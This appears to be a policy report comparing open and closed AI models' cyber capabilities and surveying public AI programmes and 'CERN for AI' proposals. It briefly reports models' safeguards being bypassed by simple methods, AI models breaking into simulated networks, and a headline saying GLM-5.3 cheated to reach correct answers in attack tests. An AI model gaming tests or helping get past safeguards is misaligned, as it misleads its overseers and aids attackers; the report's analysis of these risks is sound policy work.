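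The models in the trial were closed, but a closed model without filters is a fair stand-in for an open one because users can remove an open model's safeguards. By spring 2026, open models had caught up with the trial's models in general ability. On the research organisation Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, GPT-5, which was added to the trial near its end, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The index does not measure biology specifically. Stronger open models have also come out since, so the trial is better evidence about the open models of early 2026 than about today's.

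### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated the general gap between open and closed models by taking the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 and finding the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap averaged four months when the open model only had to be statistically hard to distinguish from the closed one, and six months when it had to score strictly higher. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release some of their best models.

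For cyberattacks, the main measurement comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. The leading open model in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, although AISI puts less weight on this result because it comes from few simulations.

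The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found similar gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February 2026 and its overall ability similar to that of one from December 2025. Z.ai released the model's successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

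| Measured by | Open models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

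The gap shows no clear trend. AISI's measure of the cyber gap has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's measure of the general gap has risen slightly above its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in how well models perform. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, a Moonshot model from July. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, first did so. The best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. A separate test involved turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, where the most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on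 average, and Kimi K3 for none.

Sources disagree about how GLM-5.3 compares with closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that open models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and benefits if governments see open models as dangerous. Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios in tests by Irregular, an AI security testing company. This was Irregular's best result for an open model. GLM-5.3 may well be able to do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview,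 but less reliably.

All these lags are measured backwards, from an open model to the closed model it has caught up with. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier, which can be longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from the first to the second. If open models improve at the same rate, they would need about eight and a half months to reach today's frontier, roughly twice the four-month lag. AISI likewise cautions that its figures don't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

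### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulation whose builders had given the network stronger security and had not planted a route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

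The network had no human defenders, however, and one standard Windows protection was off. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected company. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

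AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, a form the public doesn't get. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its rules. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The widely sold version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to give approved defenders more freedom through a programme called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks.

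Under this two-layer form of managed access, everyone can use the model for ordinary work, and a screened group can use it for security research. Z.ai instead delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of these methods worked on Anthropic's own protected models, though an independent test would be more convincing.

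### The defenders' interval

If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a company that restricts access to a dangerous ability gives defenders about that long to prepare before anyone can download something similar. Anthropic used the interval after Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to the model. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but users aren't protected from a flaw until they install the repair.

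Let *L* be the lag and *r* the time defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. After an open equivalent appears, users remain exposed for *r* − *L* months, or not at all if *r* is smaller than *L*. If the first developer publishes its model immediately, *L* is zero.

| Time to find, repair and install | Exposure if the model is open from the start | Exposure if an open equivalent takes 4 months | Exposure if it takes 7 months |
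|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | None | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

The interval helps most with software that updates itself within weeks or months. It helps less with power stations and factories, where engineers may have to visit each site or schedule a shutdown. The software developer jyn argues on a personal blog that installing repairs takes longer than writing them.

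A published repair can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, using about $1,000 of computing. Under the earlier disclosure rule *t* < *qT*, publication is worthwhile only if the repair arrives quickly, and this kind of model makes a slow repair more harmful. Mozilla could close much of this window for attack by sending out fixes sooner, whatever happens to open models. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

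OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between January and April 2027. It could easily come later, for the reasons above. A government could get a comparable model sooner by building or stealing one, so the lag delays only attackers who have to wait for an open release.

The risk a public laboratory adds depends on how far it trails the closed frontier compared with other open models. Suppose those models trail by six months. A public laboratory that matched the frontier and published at once would make new abilities freely available six months early. If it were four months behind, it would make them available two months early. If it were eight months behind, it would add almost no risk, because people could already download something as good.

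The same delay would also reduce the benefits of openness. But a frontier laboratory could set different policies for different models. It could publish a translation model immediately and hold back one that is good at breaking into networks until defenders had used it or others had matched it.

These calculations assume that the other open developers will keep publishing. Most of the leading ones are Chinese companies, which could stop for commercial reasons or because their government told them to. If they did, the interval would lengthen, and the same release by a public laboratory would add more risk.

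### Protecting the weights

Restricting access to a model works only as long as nobody steals its weights. In "Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop a leading state that makes the theft a top priority. Nevo and colleagues doubted that any developer could reach the highest level without years of work and help from governments.

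Their main recommendations were to keep few copies of the weights, store them on closely monitored systems, give very few people access, and plan for dishonest or coerced staff. CERN works in nearly the opposite way, hosting thousands of visiting researchers who help to build its equipment. A public AI laboratory could keep some of this openness by letting visitors run experiments on the model without being able to copy it, which is enough for much research. But member states might resist having few copies. If every government wanted the weights in its own national data centre, the whole project would be only as secure as the weakest centre. If there were a single copy, the host country could seize it, much as host countries could have seized the plants of the proposed Atomic Development Authority.

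Hiring staff from many countries makes vetting harder, because the laboratory must rely on foreign governments' records. A state can also pressure an employee whose family still lives there. Excluding foreigners would be a crude remedy, since some of the spies at Los Alamos were American, and it would defeat the purpose of a shared project. RAND's advice points more towards limiting what any one person can do, for example by requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights.

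AI secrets lose their value quickly, which is an advantage over nuclear ones. If open models catch up in six months, a thief who takes the weights on the first day gains a six-month lead over open models, while one who takes them five months later gains only one month. The laboratory would still need strong protection at all times, because stealing each new model would give a thief a new lead. Even a laboratory that published everything would have to guard its models during testing, or the tests could not inform the decision to publish.

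### The case for openness

Restricted access favours people the developer already knows. A large bank can register with OpenAI more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, or a hospital in a country where the company doesn't operate. The 10,000 flaws found through Project Glasswing suggest that strong models are very useful for defence, which is also a reason to give them to more defenders.

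Open models are often cheaper as well. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Defenders can run open models on their own machines without sending confidential code to a supplier, and no supplier can withdraw them. AISI warns about the risks of open models but uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Some open models need far more memory than a small organisation is likely to have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter.

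Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has carried the argument that open models are already so useful to attackers that holding back closed ones achieves little. The results for Kimi K3 count against this, at least for July 2026, because the best closed models could do serious things that Kimi K3 could not. The argument gets stronger as the gap between open and closed models narrows.

Opponents of open release reply that attackers gain privacy too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminals will get more from a fairly good model that nobody monitors than from a better one that its owner monitors. A security consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But the consultant also said, according to GuidePoint Security's copy of the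 article, that much of the AI-made attack software seen so far was not very good.

Records of actual attacks don't yet show how much risk openly released AI poses. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, but does not name the models involved. There is also no count of the flaws that defenders have repaired with open models, so the attacks can't be weighed against that benefit. Even a careful tally of known attacks would probably understate the role of open models, because companies can report misuse they see on their own servers but have no such record when an attacker runs a downloaded model.

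## The record of public AI programmes

Public programmes have trained open large language models and given them away, but these models were weaker than the best commercial models of their time. European governments announced much bigger plans in 2026. Most of the newer programmes have not had time to produce a model, so the evidence about them consists of contracts, budgets and promises.

### BLOOM

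A volunteer project called BigScience built BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the project in 2021, and more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries took part. The French state supplied computing time worth about 3 million euros on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience used 384 of the supercomputer's *GPUs*, the processors that train most AI models, for about three and a half months.

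The volunteers divided into working groups that chose the data, the design and the licence. No council of governments supervised them, so BLOOM is evidence about public funding and open release but not about joint control by states. The licence forbids uses such as giving medical advice or predicting who will commit a crime. BigScience can't enforce these restrictions well because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

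BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than OpenAI's GPT-3. In "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (2022), Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford compared 30 models, mostly on English tasks. BLOOM won about 45 percent of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy, the original GPT-3 about 54 percent, and a newer OpenAI model about 90 percent. The test was somewhat unfair to BLOOM, since only about 30 percent of its training data was in English.

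BLOOM's main weakness was that it was trained on too little text. BigScience used about 366 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), or two for each parameter. In March 2022, the same month BigScience started training, DeepMind reported that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Less than a year later, Meta released LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version was trained on a trillion tokens. That version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU, while BLOOM needed at least five of the largest GPUs.

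Few people therefore had a reason to run BLOOM for long, but the research behind it was useful to others. The financial data company Bloomberg based the design of its private model, BloombergGPT, on BLOOM's. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow later organised BigCode, a project on models for writing code, in much the same way as BigScience. Counting BLOOM's users would miss both effects.

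A richer public sponsor did better. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023 after training it for about 7 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). The model was among the strongest open models for a time. However, one government controlled the institute, and the licence restricted companies that wanted to sell access to the model.

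### Apertus

On 2 September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using up to 4,096 GPUs. The training data contained 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of the text was not in English. The larger version was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times BLOOM's ratio.

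Apertus is also more open than BLOOM. Its licence allows any lawful use, including commercial use, and the developers published the training code, intermediate versions of the model, and the scripts that rebuild the dataset. Another laboratory could in principle repeat the whole training process, which isn't possible with an open-weight model like DeepSeek's R1.

The Apertus developers tried to respect the wishes of people who publish on the web. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to stay away. The developers applied each site's current instructions to copies of its pages collected in earlier years, removing text that other developers would have kept. They also left some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model during training, to make the model less likely to memorise passages word for word.

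In "Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?" (2025), some of the same researchers measured how respecting these requests affects model performance. They trained small models with and without text from sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when text from major publishers was missing. This evidence is useful to lawmakers and other developers, and companies have little incentive to produce it while courts are still deciding whether they may train on such text.

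The larger Apertus model scored 67.5 on its developers' average of six tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, two open-weight models of similar size that were about a year old when Apertus was released. Apertus was further behind in mathematics and programming, and it was not competitive with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would have cost 12 million euros at 2 euros an hour, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading model.

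There is less evidence on who uses Apertus. The telecommunications company Swisscom offered it to business customers from the start, and a non-profit called Public AI let people outside Switzerland try it. But availability doesn't show how much a model is used, and download counts include automated systems and people who try a model once. The developers planned regular updates and specialised versions for law, health, climate science and education. In those fields, a moderately capable model with known training data would have its best chance against a stronger commercial one.

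### European money in 2026

The European programmes of 2026 are at very different stages, and adding up their announced budgets would give a misleading total.

| Programme | What it is to produce | Announced | Commitments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI-AI | A supercomputer in Finland | 387.8 million euros | Signed contract |
| SPRIND's competition | At least three new AI companies | 125 million euros | Ten teams chosen |
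| EUROPA | One large open model | Up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Winner chosen |
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven computing centres | Up to 10 billion euros of public money, at least 20 billion of private | 1 billion euros of EU money allocated by July |
| European Future AI Initiative | A research laboratory | Over 1 billion euros, partly in kind | Pledges |

LUMI-AI is the most concrete of the public AI programmes. *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal* (Hart, 2026) reports that the tender opened in May 2025, the contract followed on 31 August 2026, and the machine should be running in the second half of 2027. Going from tender to operation will therefore take at least two years, even for a familiar kind of computer. In the first half of that period, the leading AI companies released several generations of models.

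### EUROPA

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together, operates large machines that scientists use in fields from weather to chemistry. In February 2026 it and the European Commission opened a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to train one model of more than 400 billion parameters. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, gives the aim as European models that can outperform the best in the world. In June the organisers chose a consortium called EUROPA, which is to publish its model openly.

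EUROPA's computing allowance is too small for that aim. EuroHPC's four largest machines have roughly 54,000 GPUs of various ages, so 2.5 percent would be about 1,350 GPUs, or 12 million GPU-hours a year. Training Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, took 6 million GPU-hours. Training time is proportional to both parameters and tokens, so a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 34 million GPU-hours to train on the same text. The allowance would cover only a third of that text, or about 5 trillion tokens. This is about 13 tokens per parameter, which is below the 20 that DeepMind recommended but well above BLOOM's two.

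A *mixture-of-experts* model could get around this, because each token passes through only some of the parameters, which reduces the computation needed for training. Several leading Chinese developers build their models this way. The number of parameters is an even worse guide to the ability of such models than it was for BLOOM. Even so, 12 million hours at the speed Apertus achieved comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. Methods now get more out of each calculation, so EUROPA may well beat GPT-4, but overtaking the commercial models of 2027 would take a remarkable discovery.

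A more realistic standard would be whether EUROPA's model is better in Europe's smaller languages than the open models people can already download, since its openness would otherwise add little.

### The gigafactories

Gigafactories are data centres for training and adapting AI models. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities among the intended users. Applications closed on 12 November 2026. The European Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the centres running within 18 months of signing.

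Much of the public money for the planned 30 billion euros of investment is uncertain. According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, relaying a Politico report, the Commission had allocated 1 billion euros by July and planned another 4 billion in the EU's next long-term budget, which governments were still negotiating. That leaves about 5 billion for national governments to find. Public money can cover at most 35 percent of the investment. If only the first 1 billion arrived and investors contributed just the required 65 percent, total spending would be about 2.9 billion rather than 30 billion.

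Industry has shown interest. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports 76 responses to an earlier, non-binding call, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. But members of the European Parliament and industry representatives have asked whether AI companies will want that much capacity. A Commission official replied that demand already fills the existing public machines. That may be true, but many researchers use those machines free of charge, so it is weak evidence of what companies would pay for.

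Gigafactories also let their users choose what to build, so a start-up could train a closed product in the same facility where a university trains an open model. Gigafactories could still shift the direction of AI research by letting people without rich investors try out ideas, much as open access to engineered mice brought in researchers with new topics. The rules for allocating computing time will affect this more than the number of chips.

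The centres would also leave Europe dependent on foreign suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and the official who defended the plan conceded that American suppliers are everywhere.

### SPRIND's competition and the CERN model

The German federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is funding competing laboratories instead of a single centre. In July 2026 it picked ten teams from applicants in more than 30 countries (SPRIND, 2026). Three are German, two each are British, Swiss and French, and one is Italian. SPRIND drops some teams after each round. Each team can receive up to 26.5 million euros without giving up shares, but the total budget is 125 million, so most will get less.

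The brief is deliberately wide. Kooperation International's *European Sovereignty in AI* describes a search for new classes of model and cheaper training methods that would let Europe skip the current contest in language models. If Nelson was right about uncertainty in research, it is sensible to split this money among ten small projects. SPRIND also tolerates failure openly, which would be harder for a jointly governed laboratory with one flagship project.

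Up to three teams should remain in SPRIND's competition after two years. In *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, SPRIND promises to help each of them raise up to a billion euros, but most of that would have to come from investors and is not guaranteed. The winners are to be companies with products, and their investors may well object to giving the models away. The competition therefore tests whether public money can change the direction of research, but not the other parts of the package.

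CERN's joint model with Mistral is a smaller venture with a narrower purpose. The partners announced it in October under RAISE, a Commission scheme that collects contributions to scientific AI from industry and charities. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that the Commission expects the model to be the largest *foundation model* in physics. A foundation model is trained on a great deal of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the publisher Elsevier are among the first to pledge resources to RAISE. They must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the pledges each year.

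A company would be unlikely to build a physics model alone, for example, because CERN holds the data and the market is tiny. It is harder to say how far CERN's duty to publish applies to a model built jointly with a company, and this will determine whether physicists elsewhere can adapt the model or only query it.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closest to shared public development in the full sense. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, December 2026), names the European Commission as a partner alongside the seven founding states.

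EFAI is almost certainly a later version of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025 around a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the launch was due in late March. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans the next month for a non-profit laboratory that would study world models among other things, do research too early for the market, and produce spin-off companies. EFAI has the same sponsors, legal character and purpose, but "Future" has replaced "Frontier" in its name, five more states have joined, and it launched eight months late.

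The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form open to groups of at least three member states. Other states can join later. The consortium will hold the states' computing time and be the laboratory's shareholder, but the laboratory will divide the computing time among its projects. In principle, this gives its managers more freedom than ITER's had, because governments supply computing time rather than components.

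An advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and, according to Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium*, Piotr Sankowski, who directs a Polish AI institute. Members do not represent their employers. The states have not yet settled how much say each of them gets if their contributions differ, which was the question that caused the most trouble in Intelsat and ITER.

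The planned research covers *world models*, which predict how a scene will change after an action, along with new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientists. According to Libnanews, the rationale is that this work is too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for most investors, which is the gap that Nelson and Arrow described. But Google DeepMind already builds world models, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company in Paris devoted to them. EFAI would change the direction of research more by choosing questions that these companies avoid or publishing what they keep to themselves.

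Whether it will publish depends on licences that don't yet exist. The founders want both open science and spin-off companies, and these aims conflict when a discovery is valuable. They could publish everything and let the spin-offs compete on skill, or first give each spin-off a period of exclusive use. Celera's short-lived restrictions on genes suggest that even a brief period could be harmful.

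An open laboratory also needs a policy on dangerous results. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the original plan by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), described the laboratory as a place for "security-sensitive and dual-use work" and urged strong protection against espionage. The laboratory would have to keep part of that work closed. Deciding which part would be easier before the first researchers arrive, since scientists who joined for the open science might otherwise feel misled. CFG also recommended moving away from decisions by consensus, which would make it possible to outvote a state that objected to a release.

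### What EFAI's money would buy

The French presidency values the first phase's resources at more than 1 billion euros, including the 800 million from private partners. Super Express attributes the whole 800 million to two of them, AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retailer Schwarz. The laboratory can't pay salaries with computing time, and nobody has published how much of the 800 million it will receive in cash.

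A gift in kind can also benefit the supplier that makes it. Researchers who spend five years writing software for AMD's chips will find it easier to recommend those chips afterwards. The public may benefit too, since a second strong chip supplier would reduce everyone's dependence on Nvidia, but the laboratory itself is best served by using whatever hardware suits the experiment.

The seven states may add 100 million GPU-hours a year, which at 2 euros an hour would be worth 1 billion euros over five years. With the partners' 800 million, the total would be 1.8 billion, so the figure of "more than 1 billion" probably includes the public hours at a low price or omits most of them.

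A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 GPUs running continuously for a year. The table compares this with other programmes. Its last row assumes that each GPU uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networks.

| Programme or site | GPU-hours | GPUs running for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, training | 1.1 million | 125 |
| Apertus, larger version | 6 million | 680 |
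| Falcon 180B, training | 7 million | 800 |
| EUROPA, maximum allowance | About 12 million | 1,350 |
| EFAI, under consideration | 100 million a year | 11,400 |
| Smallest planned gigafactory | 219 million a year | 25,000 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | About 4 billion a year | About 470,000 |

EFAI's allowance would be very large for academic research, enough to repeat the training of the larger Apertus 16 times a year. But the hours will probably come from several machines. If each of the seven states supplied an equal share from its own computer, each would provide about 1,600 GPUs, fewer than half of the 4,096 that the Swiss connected for Apertus. A state could help by giving EFAI a whole machine for a month instead of part of one all year.

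The allowance is small compared with what industry has. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts, which is about 40 times what 11,400 GPUs would draw. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train its July 2025 model, Grok 4. At the speed Apertus achieved, EFAI would need five years of all its public hours to do that many. Newer chips would shorten this considerably, but xAI and its rivals will have them too.

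The gap in money is even wider. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for the year, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised their plans. At that rate, the four companies would spend 1 billion euros every 14 hours. The entire gigafactory programme, including its private money, would equal less than 5 percent of their planned spending for the year. The companies' figures are also plans, and they overstate spending on model development because much of the money goes to serving customers.

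CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model is growing 3.5-fold each year. If that continued, a laboratory whose fixed budget could pay for one such model would be able to pay for less than a fortieth of one three years later. It would be unrealistic to expect EFAI to keep up with the companies in general ability, and its founders now emphasise other kinds of research.

New ideas can cost much less to develop than finished products. In 2017 Google researchers trained the larger version of the first *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, on eight GPUs in three and a half days. EFAI could run an experiment of that size thousands of times. But a promising method has to work at large scale before anyone can be sure of its value. If EFAI published such a method, the companies with the largest computers would probably be the first to profit from it. Society might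 still benefit a good deal, but Europe would not gain much of the independence its leaders want.

### Programmes in the United States

The two main American programmes have different aims from EFAI's. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing, data and models. A federal task force recommended in January 2023 that Congress spend 2.6 billion dollars on it over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a much smaller pilot a year later, relying heavily on contributions from other agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By August 2025 the pilot had supplied more than 400 research teams. The NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for up to 35 million dollars over five years, which would pay for coordination but few computers.

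NAIRR has no laboratory or model of its own, so it can be judged fairly only by what its users do. They choose their own topics, an approach supported by the evidence from the Air Force's open contracts. Its dependence on donated computing is a weakness, because a company can withdraw its help or offer only what it has to spare.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories and to train AI models on them for science and national security. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and sets a deadline of August 2026 for showing that the platform works on at least one problem. In December 2025 the department announced over 320 million dollars of investment, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed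 agreements to cooperate.

The mission can influence the direction of research because the government picks the problems, including fusion energy and critical materials. The mission also has access to much larger computers than EFAI does. Nvidia and Oracle agreed in October 2025 to build a machine with 100,000 GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory, almost nine times EFAI's possible allowance. But one government controls the mission, and the order requires it to vet users and protect sensitive data, so foreign researchers can't count on access.

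The United States also has a public programme for open models. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for scientists. Nvidia's share was slightly more than half. The institute already published its models with their training data and code. A government that wants open models may get them faster by funding an established team like this one than by founding a laboratory.

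## Proposals for an open public alternative to commercial developers

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017. GCSP, a security policy centre in the same city, calls the idea popular but ambiguous, because its supporters disagree about whether the institution should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research. A reply to a reader of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, refers to a catalogue of 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the name, compiled by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank. The essayist wrote the reply with Anthropic's Claude, so its claims call for some caution. According to the reply, the name can mean a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to make Europe competitive in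 computing power, or a joint project to build frontier models.

The proposed institutions differ greatly in size. Ho and colleagues describe a project that would give leading safety researchers computing time and access to advanced models. Baldi, a computer scientist in California, wants a facility comparable to the Large Hadron Collider for university scientists. He argues that shared clusters costing 10 to 100 million dollars are too small by a factor of at least 100, which implies a cost of at least a billion dollars. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) would move frontier training into one international facility. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours pooling the resources of many countries and companies.

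Three other designs would leave the companies in place and add a public developer beside them. The most detailed comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its report *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wants a research centre founded by treaty. Its chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, made the case in the news service Science|Business. Public AI, the non-profit that offers the Swiss model Apertus to users abroad, published *An Airbus for AI* (2025), which announces a plan by Joshua Tan, Diane Coyle and two colleagues for a laboratory run jointly by governments and companies.

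| | Centre for Future Generations | CAIRNE | Public AI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, mostly up front | Public money only, committed by treaty | Public and private |
| Membership | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada, with partial members later | EU states and like-minded countries | Countries other than the United States and China |
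| Decision rule | A board of states, with votes partly weighted by investment | A council with a scientific and a political delegate from each state | Not specified |
| Release rule | Open at first, more restricted as models become dangerous | Not specified | "Open infrastructure", without licence terms |
| Security | Two tiers, with sensitive work done in-house | Not specified | Not specified |

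### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

Petropoulos and colleagues name their proposal after CERN but take most of its working methods from ARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the ARPANET. Programme directors would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. Those who succeeded would get five to seven years and wide freedom to hire people and award grants. A success rate of around 10 percent would be acceptable if the successes were large enough. Each programme would have to address a problem that companies and universities were unlikely to take on, since otherwise public money would not change what gets built. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, because spending might otherwise shift towards work with quick results.

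About 25 billion euros would pay for data centres. The total is a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment*. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that 400 million euros buys and connects about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two GPUs. At that price, 25 billion would buy about 620,000 GPUs, more than the estimated 470,000 in xAI's Colossus 2, though spending on buildings and power supplies would reduce the number. EFAI's possible allowance is equivalent to 11,400 GPUs. AI chips last only about four years, so if half of the 25 billion went on chips, replacing them would cost about 3 billion euros a year. The blueprint therefore calls for long-term commitments beyond the first three years, but doesn't say how large they should be.

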